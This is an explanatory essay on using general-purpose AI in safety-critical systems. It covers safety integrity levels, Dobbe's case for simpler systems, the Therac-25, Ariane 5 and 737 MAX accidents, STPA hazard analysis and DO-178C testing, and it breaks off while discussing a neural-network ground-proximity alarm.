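# General-Purpose AI in Safety-Critical Systems: Complexity, Opacity and the Lessons of Software Safety

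## The question and the terms it depends on

General-purpose AI in safety-critical systems means the use of broad AI models, which can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject, in machines and procedures that can injure or kill people. For example, a hospital might have infusion pumps that deliver drugs into patients' veins at a rate a nurse enters from a doctor's order. A supplier offers software in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and often images, reads the patient's chart and latest blood results and sets the rate itself. In trials, the model's doses usually match those of the hospital's pharmacists, but nobody, including the supplier, can explain how the model arrives at a particular dose. The hospital has to decide whether to use the software.

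Engineers have faced such decisions since computers took over aircraft controls and radiotherapy machines, and they have terms for discussing them. A safety-critical system is one whose misbehaviour can directly or indirectly injure or kill people. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University (CCSU), which follow Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, distinguish two types. In a primary safety-critical system, such as the controller inside the pump, a software failure makes the hardware fail and immediately threatens people. A secondary safety-critical system puts a fault into another system, which then hurts someone.

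An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm, such as an insulin overdose. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident under some conditions in its environment. An insulin pump running at ten times the intended rate is a hazard from the first second. If a nurse notices the rate on the display and corrects it in time, the hazard ends and no accident happens.

A specification states what a system must do and must never do, precisely enough to check against. A safety function is an action that keeps a system in a safe state or brings it to one. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, illustrates both in its basic guide (IEC, 2004) with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The requirement is roughly that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade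 within one second. Anyone with a ruler and a stopwatch can check that. Requirements for the pump are harder to specify. "Never exceed this rate for this drug and this body weight" is also precise enough to check, but "choose a suitable dose for this patient" is too vague. The pump's safe state is also less obvious, because a stopped blade hurts nobody, while a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug may die if the flow stops.

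General-purpose AI is a model that can do a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to them. LLMs are the most familiar example. Narrow AI, by contrast, does little beyond a specific task, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Opacity is the lack of a usable account of how a model turns inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that researchers could not produce such accounts for general-purpose AI in terms a human can follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) added that even developers often find it difficult to predict how their models will behave. An opaque model may still be right nearly all the time, but its opacity removes one way to find out in advance when it will be wrong.

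### Safety is not reliability

Reliability is how consistently a part meets its specification. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it is a property of the whole system in its setting. People often confuse the two, and the hospital would too if it took the model's good trial results as proof that the pumps were safe.

Suppose the pump always delivers the commanded rate and the software follows its specification exactly, but the specification was written for adults and the patient is a child. The child gets an overdose even though every part has worked. The CCSU notes list such specification errors among the reasons why reliable systems can be unsafe, along with correct commands given at the wrong time. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives another example, a facial recognition system so accurate that it reliably picks out the people a hostile user wants to marginalise.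 The harm there comes from the user's purpose, but the overdose shows that a reliable system can also cause harm when everyone means well.

A system can also tolerate a model's errors. Airlines plan flights with weather forecasts, some of them now from AI models, and the forecasts are sometimes wrong. Dobbe points out that this is usually acceptable because real-time measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for unpredicted weather. There is time for new information to arrive between the error and its consequence. A pump that acts on the model's dose at once has no such delay and gets no new information, unless someone builds them in.

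The two properties can conflict. A pump that halts whenever two of its sensors disagree delivers its drug less reliably than one that keeps running, but for many drugs it is safer.

### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

Reliability still matters. When a part carries out a safety function, its failure rate directly affects how often people get hurt, and engineers quantify it. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems and the basis for many industries' own standards, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Analysts choose the level based on how severe the injury would be and how often people are exposed to the danger.

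The numbers come in two forms because some safety functions almost never have to act. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classes a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, as low-demand, and the measure is how often it fails when needed. A function that acts more often is in high-demand or continuous mode, and the measure is dangerous failures per hour. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on testing image classifiers, gives the upper limit for each level in both modes. Each band spans a factor of ten.

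| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

At SIL 2, the level the IEC guide gives its blade cover, a shutdown that rarely has to act may fail at most once in a hundred demands. A function that runs continuously may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, or about 114 years. But a hospital group that runs 1,000 pumps around the clock accumulates nearly nine million pump-hours a year. It should therefore expect about nine dangerous failures a year at the SIL 2 limit, and one in about eleven years at the SIL 4 limit.

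*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, describes SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years (the strict end of the band) and observes that AI models fall short of this, since they typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. That is probably right, but the two figures are in different units. SIL 4 limits dangerous failures over time, while accuracy measures errors per decision, whether or not they are dangerous. To compare them for the pump, suppose that the model revises the dose every minute, that it is right 99% of the time, and that only one error in a thousand could hurt anyone. It then makes an error about every hundred minutes and produces a dangerous dose about every ten weeks, which is about 600 times the rate SIL 2 allows. The hospital could close that gap with a far more accurate model or, without making the model more reliable, with a pump that stops most wrong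 doses from reaching the patient.

### What job the model has

Everything so far assumes that the model sets the dose. It could do other jobs around the same pump, and the answer may differ for each. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), treats three situations separately: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Hospitals would also use AI in two lesser roles, paperwork and advice.

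If the model only writes documents, such as the summary of a patient's hospital stay, a mistake does harm only when someone relies on it. For example, a wrong body weight in the summary can easily lead to a wrong dose on another ward two days later.

If the model advises, it proposes a rate, which a nurse accepts or rejects. Where safety depends on the nurse catching a bad proposal, the nurse is part of the safety function and has a failure rate too. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. The IEC guide counts decision-support tools as safety-related where wrong results affect safety, even though the tools don't operate any equipment themselves.

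If the model controls the pump, as in the supplier's offer, its errors affect the dose immediately, but the pump can still have a fixed upper limit that the model cannot override. The most demanding role is last safeguard, where the model monitors the pump and stops it when a dose looks wrong. If the model fails in that role, nothing else protects the patient, and the figures in the SIL table apply to the model itself.

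Engineers might instead use the model only while designing the pump, to draft a list of hazards or safety requirements, so that it never runs in the hospital. The CCSU notes call this a reasonable way to start but warn that an LLM may leave out hazards that only specialists know and may present invented ones with unwarranted confidence. Engineers have months to notice a missing hazard, which is longer than the nurse has, but if they miss it, it goes into every pump the company sells.

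Under IEC 61508, if one system carries out several safety functions without sufficient independence between them, the entire system must meet the strictest level that applies to any of them. This rule matters especially for a broad model, whose appeal is that it can do several of these jobs at once. A single model that both set the doses and checked them would have to meet the level required of the check in everything it did. It would also be a poor check, because whatever caused it to set a wrong dose could also cause it to approve that dose.

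### Dobbe's case for simpler systems

Dobbe, who works on the safety of AI systems at Delft University of Technology, published the brief with the facial recognition and weather examples on 5 February 2025, in reply to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which had come out a week earlier. The brief begins with the report's definition of the safety of an AI system as the property of "avoiding harmful outputs". The report's examples are dangerous information, nefarious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. Dobbe objects that this definition concentrates on the model's outputs. Whether an output hurts anyone also depends on users, operators, working procedures and connected equipment, so safety is a property of the system and nobody can establish it for a model alone. The IEC guide had made the same point about machinery in 2004.

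The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is somewhat closer to his view than the earlier edition. It defines safety as "being unlikely to cause harm", whether through misuse or malfunction, and its glossary has a new entry for a method of hazard analysis that covers interactions between parts, people and surroundings. It still defines an AI system as models plus other components, such as a chat interface, and does not include people in that definition.

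Dobbe next turns to what Nancy Leveson, the engineer on whose textbooks he relies, calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has none of the physical limits that constrain a bridge designer, so designers keep adding to it until nobody understands the whole. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, because their makers want them to do nearly everything and nobody can see how they work. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) gives a reason why careful engineering of the model does not solve this problem. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, but not the behaviour it learns.

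Dobbe infers from this that developers cannot rule out unsafe outputs at the level of the model. The 2025 report supports him, as it found no method that could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, and the 2026 edition still describes the techniques for managing risk as "improving but insufficient". In his view, designers must therefore either arrange the model's surroundings so that unsafe outputs do no damage, or conclude that such outputs are unacceptable in this use and reconsider the model. He thinks the more logical choice for many safety-critical uses may be to leave out general-purpose AI and build something less complex that engineers can analyse. Regulators have long taken a similar view of technology in general, and HSE tells operators of hazardous plants to favour simple solutions over complex ones.

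Dobbe's argument is strong up to the point about unsafe outputs and looser after it. If safety belongs to systems, then a component that sometimes produces unsafe outputs does not by itself make the system unsafe, as the weather forecasts show. The conclusion "use something simpler" needs a further premise, either that the surroundings cannot catch the model's errors well enough in the use at hand, or that a simpler system would do the job about as well. Both are questions of fact, with different answers for a drug pump and a flight plan, and Dobbe argues more from principle than from failure data.

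Dobbe also overstates his own conclusion. In the heading of his closing section he calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron", but he limits the recommendation beneath it to "many" contexts and qualifies it with "may". The heading doesn't follow from his premise that no model can be safe in isolation, because the same is true of a valve or a line of ordinary code, so the premise gives no reason to single out general-purpose AI. Some researchers defend a flat prohibition in particular fields, as the engineer Missy Cummings does for generative AI in weapons, but Dobbe's reasoning can support only the milder claim that many safety-critical uses should get simpler systems.

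Two other views compete with it. Supporters of one accept that nobody should trust the model alone, so they pair it with a simpler, verified monitor that can force the system into a safe state. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this for cars, and the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for it more generally. Supporters of the other argue that a long record of use with few injuries is better evidence of safety than any account of a model's inner workings, and that rejecting a system with such a record can lead to deaths.

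## How complexity made conventional software dangerous

Dobbe's argument for simpler systems draws on accidents with ordinary software, which people wrote line by line and could read afterwards. If complexity made even that software dangerous, we have more reason to worry about models that nobody can read. But complexity was only one cause of those accidents, and how much it contributed varied.

### The curse of flexibility

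The curse of flexibility, an idea Dobbe takes from Leveson, follows from the reason companies use computers. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson argues that they do so mainly to escape the limits of mechanical parts, and that without those limits there is no simple way to tell when a design has become too complex to manage. An extra mechanical part adds cost and weight and may get in the way of other parts, while a programmer can add a function just by typing it. A convoluted program is no harder to write than a clean one, and probably easier.

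The program gets harder to understand with each addition. Ten functions can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred functions in 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more. The number of states the program can be in grows faster still, because every extra yes-or-no setting doubles it. Leveson's model of the logic in TCAS II, which helps airliners avoid mid-air collisions, has about 10⁴⁰ states, as many as 133 such settings would produce. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of these states before the system goes into service.

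Complexity also makes it harder to specify what a program must never do. Leveson describes a military aircraft whose computer kept the plane level by balancing the release of bombs and empty fuel tanks. It did this even when the plane was upside down, so a bomb or tank fell onto the wing, dented it and rolled off. The computer did what its designers had specified, but they had not considered inverted flight. According to Leveson, almost all software-related accidents of the previous two decades came from wrong or incomplete requirements, and the code usually did what its programmers intended. The best-known software accidents are exceptions that did involve coding mistakes.

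### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died of the effects. Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

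The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current it used for electron treatment. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. In a third position, which staff used to aim the machine, the turntable held only a mirror, and the beam should have been off. The hazard was that the machine could fire a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

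An older model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically block an action until the conditions for it are right. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had written that software over several years, partly from routines for older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and did not consider any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a reason for the figure.

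The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. The physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire without spreading the electron beam, and its engineers said it could not. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five times during one treatment. The display showed after each stop that the patient had received no dose, and the operator kept pressing a key to continue until the machine no longer allowed it. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch on the turntable, changed the design, and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns that December, the hospital ruled out the machine as the cause, partly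 because of this claim.

The cause was discovered in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed the return key several times to get back to the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed a dose far below the prescription, because the sensors could not measure such an intense beam. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 such messages on some days, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The intercom was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could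 not tell that the patient was already getting up to find help. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction before treating another man, who died within three weeks.

Once the operator had filled in the form, one part of the program set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for corrections the whole time, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several magnets. A later correction still changed the screen, and a separate part of the program moved the turntable to match, but the beam settings stayed as they were. The patient therefore got a beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position, and nothing in the program compared the two. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time.

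Only a fast typist could trigger the fault. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing wrong. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator and realised that the fault depended on her typing speed. He had to practise before he could produce it at will, and AECL reproduced it only after he told its engineers to type faster.

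As a stopgap, AECL told hospitals to pull the cap off the cursor key and tape its switch open. This could not help the sixth patient, treated in Yakima in January 1987, because a different fault injured him. While staff prepared a treatment, the program ran a test routine several hundred times. Each run added one to a counter, and another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th run it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments, with the turntable still in the aiming position. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL removed the fault by having the program store a fixed number instead of counting.

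The editing fault had also been in the Therac-20. The University of Chicago used one to train students. Its physicist, Frank Borger, had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when a new class arrived, then ran without trouble for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing were setting off the same fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

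The same mistake killed people on one machine and blew fuses on the other, and the main relevant difference was protection that did not depend on the software. This is better evidence for independent safeguards than for simple software. The program was small enough to run on a computer with 32K of memory, and its complexity came from concurrent tasks that changed each other's data. Leveson calls the design unnecessarily complex for such critical software in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware* (1995). She thinks standard tests would probably have missed the known faults. She also points out that the software was highly reliable. It had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

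An official at the US Food and Drug Administration later wrote that the agency could not be certain the software was free of dangerous errors, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe. One of these features was a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

### A reused program and a single sensor

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and orientation. The software had worked well on the Ariane 4. One routine aligned the system before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on earlier Ariane rockets this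 allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989, and the Ariane 5 did not need it.

The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster than the old one. The alignment routine converted a number that depended on this speed to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767, and the number soon exceeded that limit. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that broken hardware had caused it and that the backup would take over. But the backup, with identical hardware and software, had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main unit then sent diagnostic data to the flight computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

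This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. A backup unit protects against worn-out components because two components rarely wear out at the same time, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Different software in the backup might have saved the rocket, although experiments show that separate teams of programmers sometimes make the same errors.

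Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to limit the load on the processor and believed these values could never get too large. That was true on the Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against the flight path of the Ariane 5, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulated flights but dropped the idea in 1992. The Inquiry Board concluded that reviewers had failed to notice how little the remaining tests covered.

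Complexity is part of the explanation, since the assumption about the three variables was buried in so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. The Inquiry Board also made Leveson's general point, writing that software's flexibility encourages demanding requirements, which lead to programs that are difficult to assess.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The MAX was the latest version of a 1960s design, with larger engines that affected its handling. As Claims Journal reported in *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), the plane tended to pitch up, and Boeing added a software function called MCAS to counter this. MCAS was also meant to make the plane feel the same to pilots as earlier 737s, according to Fortune (2020). During development, Boeing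 extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail further. Yet it could act on readings from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The curse of flexibility helps explain why MCAS existed, because adding a software function must have looked far easier than changing the airframe. It does less to explain why the function was dangerous. Engineers had known long before software that one broken part should not be able to bring down an aircraft, and the problem with MCAS was not hard to see. As early as 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, later required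 MCAS to use two sensors instead of one.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no single cause of the crashes. It blamed faulty technical assumptions, pressure to keep production moving, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

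### Two theories of accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. Their interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Their tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. With enough of both, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system makes them likely in the long run, even if they are rare.

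The Therac-25 had both properties. Its tasks interfered with each other invisibly, and the overdose at Tyler took less than a second. The airline flight plans in the previous section have much looser coupling, because hours may pass between a wrong forecast and the storm. Software tends to increase both properties. Leveson explains that software often controls how a machine's other parts interact and can connect almost any part to any other, which mechanical linkages could not do.

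Perrow's critics answered that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what became known as high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. The group attributed their good records to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even junior staff could stop an operation.

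The Space Shuttle's control software is a programming example of the same thing. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, calls it highly complex for its time yet extraordinarily free of errors in flight, and credits careful analysis of requirements and a rigorous process. The Shuttle as a whole gives Perrow's critics less support. NASA lost two Shuttles with their crews, and Leveson attributes the loss of *Columbia* at least as much to the organisation as to the technology. The dispute is hard to settle with examples because Perrow did not predict how often accidents would happen. Ten years without an accident may show that he was wrong or only that the accident has not happened yet.

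Leveson's own theory starts from accidents in which nothing broke. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed. According to the official investigation, its legs had produced a brief false signal, as was normal, when they unfolded during the descent. But the software engineers had been told that a signal from the legs meant the craft had landed, so the program shut off the engines too early. The legs and the program both worked as specified, but the designers had missed how the false signal would affect the program.

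Engineers will not find this kind of problem by looking for broken parts, so Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. Every system has safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers enforce them by giving commands and receiving feedback about the results. A controller can be a program, a pilot, a company's management or a regulator. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, whether or not any part has failed.

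From this theory she developed a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the accidents and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, their commands and their feedback, and ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they look for circumstances that could lead a controller to give an unsafe command. Applied to the Therac-25, with the program as controller and "beam on" as the command, the central step looks like this:

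| How the command could go wrong | What would happen |
|---|---|
| The program does not give it when it should | The patient misses a treatment but gets no overdose |
| The program gives it in the wrong situation | A full-strength beam fires with the turntable set for electrons or for aiming |
| The program gives it too early | The beam starts while the turntable is still moving |
| The command stays in force too long | The beam continues after the patient has received the prescribed dose |

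The second and third rows lead to the constraint that the beam must stay off unless the turntable is in the right position for the beam's strength. The analysts then ask how the program could violate this constraint. The program might use an outdated prescription, as at Tyler, or skip the check, as at Yakima. It might also receive a false signal from a switch, which was AECL's theory about Hamilton. The analysts can see, without finding the actual bugs, that all three possibilities require the same protection, a device outside the program that checks the turntable and blocks the beam. AECL's final repairs included interlocks of this kind.

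Hindsight makes this example easier. AECL's engineers knew that a misplaced turntable was dangerous, but their analysis still went wrong because they assumed the software would work. STPA also does not produce a failure rate that can be compared with a safety integrity level. Its advantage is that it makes engineers ask what happens if the program does the wrong thing, even when they do not know why it would.

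Leveson is less pessimistic than Perrow. In her 2019 essay she considers two responses to accidents that arise from interactions. Designers could simplify systems so far that they might no longer do their jobs, or they could remove as much complexity as is practical and analyse the rest with better methods. She regards the second as more realistic and has based her research on it. Her prohibition on AI in that essay applies to the command and control of nuclear weapons, where she would also keep ordinary software to a minimum. Her "curse of flexibility" is an argument for limiting complexity, and she accepts a good deal of complex software in cars and aircraft.

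### What the accidents can and cannot show

The mistakes were simple enough that a competent engineer who knew where to look could have understood any of them quickly. The Therac-25's counter was too small, the Ariane 5's program tried to store a number that did not fit, and MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on one sensor. Complexity made the first two mistakes hard to find, because the Therac-25's depended on the timing of several tasks and the Ariane 5's was obscured by the large number of documents. Complexity explains much less about the 737 MAX, since a test pilot had already seen the danger.

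Management failures at AECL may have done as much harm as the faulty software. A more honest manufacturer would probably have had fewer victims, even with the same code. By November 1985 the company had received notice of a lawsuit over the Marietta overdose. That month Canada's radiation regulator asked it to install an independent interlock on the turntable and to stop operators from restarting the machine with one key. AECL did neither at the time, and four more patients received overdoses. The interlock would very probably have protected the last of them, who was injured with the turntable in the aiming position. Leveson and Turner report that when the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler asked about similar accidents, AECL told both that there had been none.

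A more basic problem with drawing lessons from accidents is that people investigate programs that fail, but not equally complex programs that have worked for twenty years. Three disasters can therefore show how complexity contributes to accidents, but not how often it does. Airlines keep the kind of record needed to estimate that frequency, one that includes uneventful days.

The first jet airliners had dials and analogue electronics. Later generations added digital displays and computers for navigation, and since 1988 many airliners have been "fly-by-wire", with computers between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the aircraft. Airliners came to depend on far more software, while accident rates fell sharply. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (Airbus, 2026) gives ten-year average rates for each generation. The last average for the first generation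 was 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights. In the ten years to 2025, the rate was 0.14 for the third generation, which has digital displays, and 0.04 for the fly-by-wire generation.

Airbus has a stake in these numbers, because its own aircraft made 79% of the fly-by-wire flights in 2025. It also left out the crash of a fly-by-wire Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the rate by less than 0.01. The more serious problem is that other things also improved a good deal over those decades, and Airbus itself gives credit to regulation, training and safety culture. Comparing the last two generations is somewhat better, since both figures cover the same ten years, but the fly-by-wire aircraft are newer on average and may belong to different airlines.

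The figures for particular types of accident are more informative, because engineers added some software to prevent those types. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly into the ground. Airbus reports in *Accident Rates* that these warnings, together with digital displays and navigation computers, helped to cut such fatal crashes by 87% between the second and third generations. In fly-by-wire aircraft, software also keeps the plane within safe limits of speed and angle, even if the pilot's commands would exceed them. The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control was 91% lower in these aircraft than in the third generation, and the fly-by-wire fleet had none in the ten years to 2025. Leveson once argued that the automation of the Airbus A320, the first of these aircraft, was the main cause of its early accidents. She may have been right about those accidents, but the longer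 record makes it hard to believe that the automation made flying more dangerous overall.

This does not justify every additional function. The 737 MAX belongs to the third generation in Airbus's figures, and its two crashes are part of the 0.14. MCAS and the fly-by-wire protections both move an aircraft without the pilot's command, so automatic control alone does not explain why MCAS was deadly. A terrain warning is easier to make safe, because it leaves the controls to the pilots and a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary climb. A function's danger depends on how much it can do when its information is wrong and whether anything can stop it, both of which are hard to judge from the amount of code.

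The record therefore supports the claim that complexity is dangerous when it hides how parts interact and nothing independent limits the damage. The best evidence is the Therac-20 and Therac-25, which shared the same hidden fault, though only the Therac-20 had independent protection. The record does not support a broader rule that more software means more deaths.

Aviation could also learn from its crashes, an advantage that did not depend on simple software. Investigators could usually find out what had gone wrong, and manufacturers could then correct it across the whole fleet. Leveson calls this approach "fly-fix-fly" and writes that it works well where designs and technology are relatively stable, but less well when a new technology leads to radically new designs.

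## What engineers check inside software, and what a neural network hides

Before new software flies on an airliner, the manufacturer has to show regulators how it built and checked the program. Manufacturers usually do this by following DO-178C, an aviation standard that sets the level of checking a program needs according to the worst effect its failure could have. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* lists these effects and notes that outsiders review the work at four stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for each level, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* describes the testing for each.

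| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As level B, plus the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As level C, plus both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | As level D, plus every statement in the code and abnormal inputs |
| D | Minor | 26 | Every requirement |

Software at a fifth level, E, has no effect on safety and needs no testing.

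### How three lines of code earn approval

Take an alarm that warns pilots when they are near the ground with the wheels still up. The requirement is that it sounds when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground with its landing gear up, or when the altimeter has failed, and that it otherwise stays silent. A programmer turns this into three lines:

```
if (height < 500 and gear_up) or altimeter_failed
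then alarm = on
else alarm = off
```

Reviewers read the requirements and the code to check that every requirement has code that carries it out and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. Suppose the programmer had added a fourth line that silences the alarm during maintenance, and then forgotten to remove it. No requirement accounts for that line, so a reviewer would ask why it is there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this check "innocuity". It requires that anything in the program that does not come from a requirement has no unacceptable effect. Reviewers also check that the specification matches the requirements and that the code matches the specification.

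Testers then write tests from the requirement rather than from the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which covers the previous version of the standard, explains that testers who work from the code tend to take whatever it does as correct and cannot discover a requirement that the programmer forgot. Engineers run the tests first, and only then measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

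That measurement can be lax or strict. One test at 400 feet and another at 600 feet, both with the gear up and the altimeter working, run all three lines and produce both outcomes. But they would also pass if the programmer had left out the landing gear and the altimeter altogether. At level A, testers must therefore show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), and NASA requires it for its own safety-critical software. Four tests are enough for the alarm:

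| Height | Landing gear | Altimeter | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | Up | Working | On |
| 600 feet | Up | Working | Off |
| 400 feet | Down | Working | Off |
| 400 feet | Down | Failed | On |

Testing every combination of three conditions would take only eight tests, but Hayhurst and colleagues report that real airborne software contains decisions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

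Engineers can sometimes also prove mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input, such as every height at which the alarm could be. Such proofs have usually been too laborious for large programs. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that LLMs are making them feasible at a much larger scale, so general-purpose AI could make aircraft software safer without being installed on the aircraft.

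The alarm could pass all these checks and still be a bad alarm. Pilots raise the landing gear seconds after take-off, well below 500 feet, so the alarm would sound on almost every departure. The code correctly implements a wrong requirement, and Leveson blames most software accidents on this kind of mistake.

Even so, the checks do something for safety that counting failures cannot. Rushby and colleagues point out that assessors don't expect to find faults at this stage, and that finding any would cast doubt on the whole development process. What the assessors gain is confidence that the program contains no fault that could cause a serious failure. If p is the probability that it contains none, and q is the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight, then:

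probability of no failure in n flights = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If p is 0.99, an aircraft type has at least a 99% chance of never suffering such a failure, even over 100 million flights. If p is zero and q is one in a million, the chance of no failure is about 37% after a million flights and almost zero after 100 million. The theory's weakness is that p comes from expert judgement. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail.

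### The same alarm as a neural network

Suppose the company replaces the three lines with a neural network. The company collects 200,000 moments from recorded flights, each with the height, speed, rate of climb and gear position, and pays experienced pilots to label each one "alarm" or "silence". The network is a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start random, and training software adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs match most of the labels.

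This may well produce a better alarm. The pilots will have labelled take-offs "silence", so the network will probably learn not to sound the alarm while the aircraft climbs, an exception that the people who wrote the requirement forgot. Networks are even more useful where nobody can write the rule. For example, no engineer can list the conditions that make an arrangement of pixels a runway, but almost anyone can label photographs of runways.

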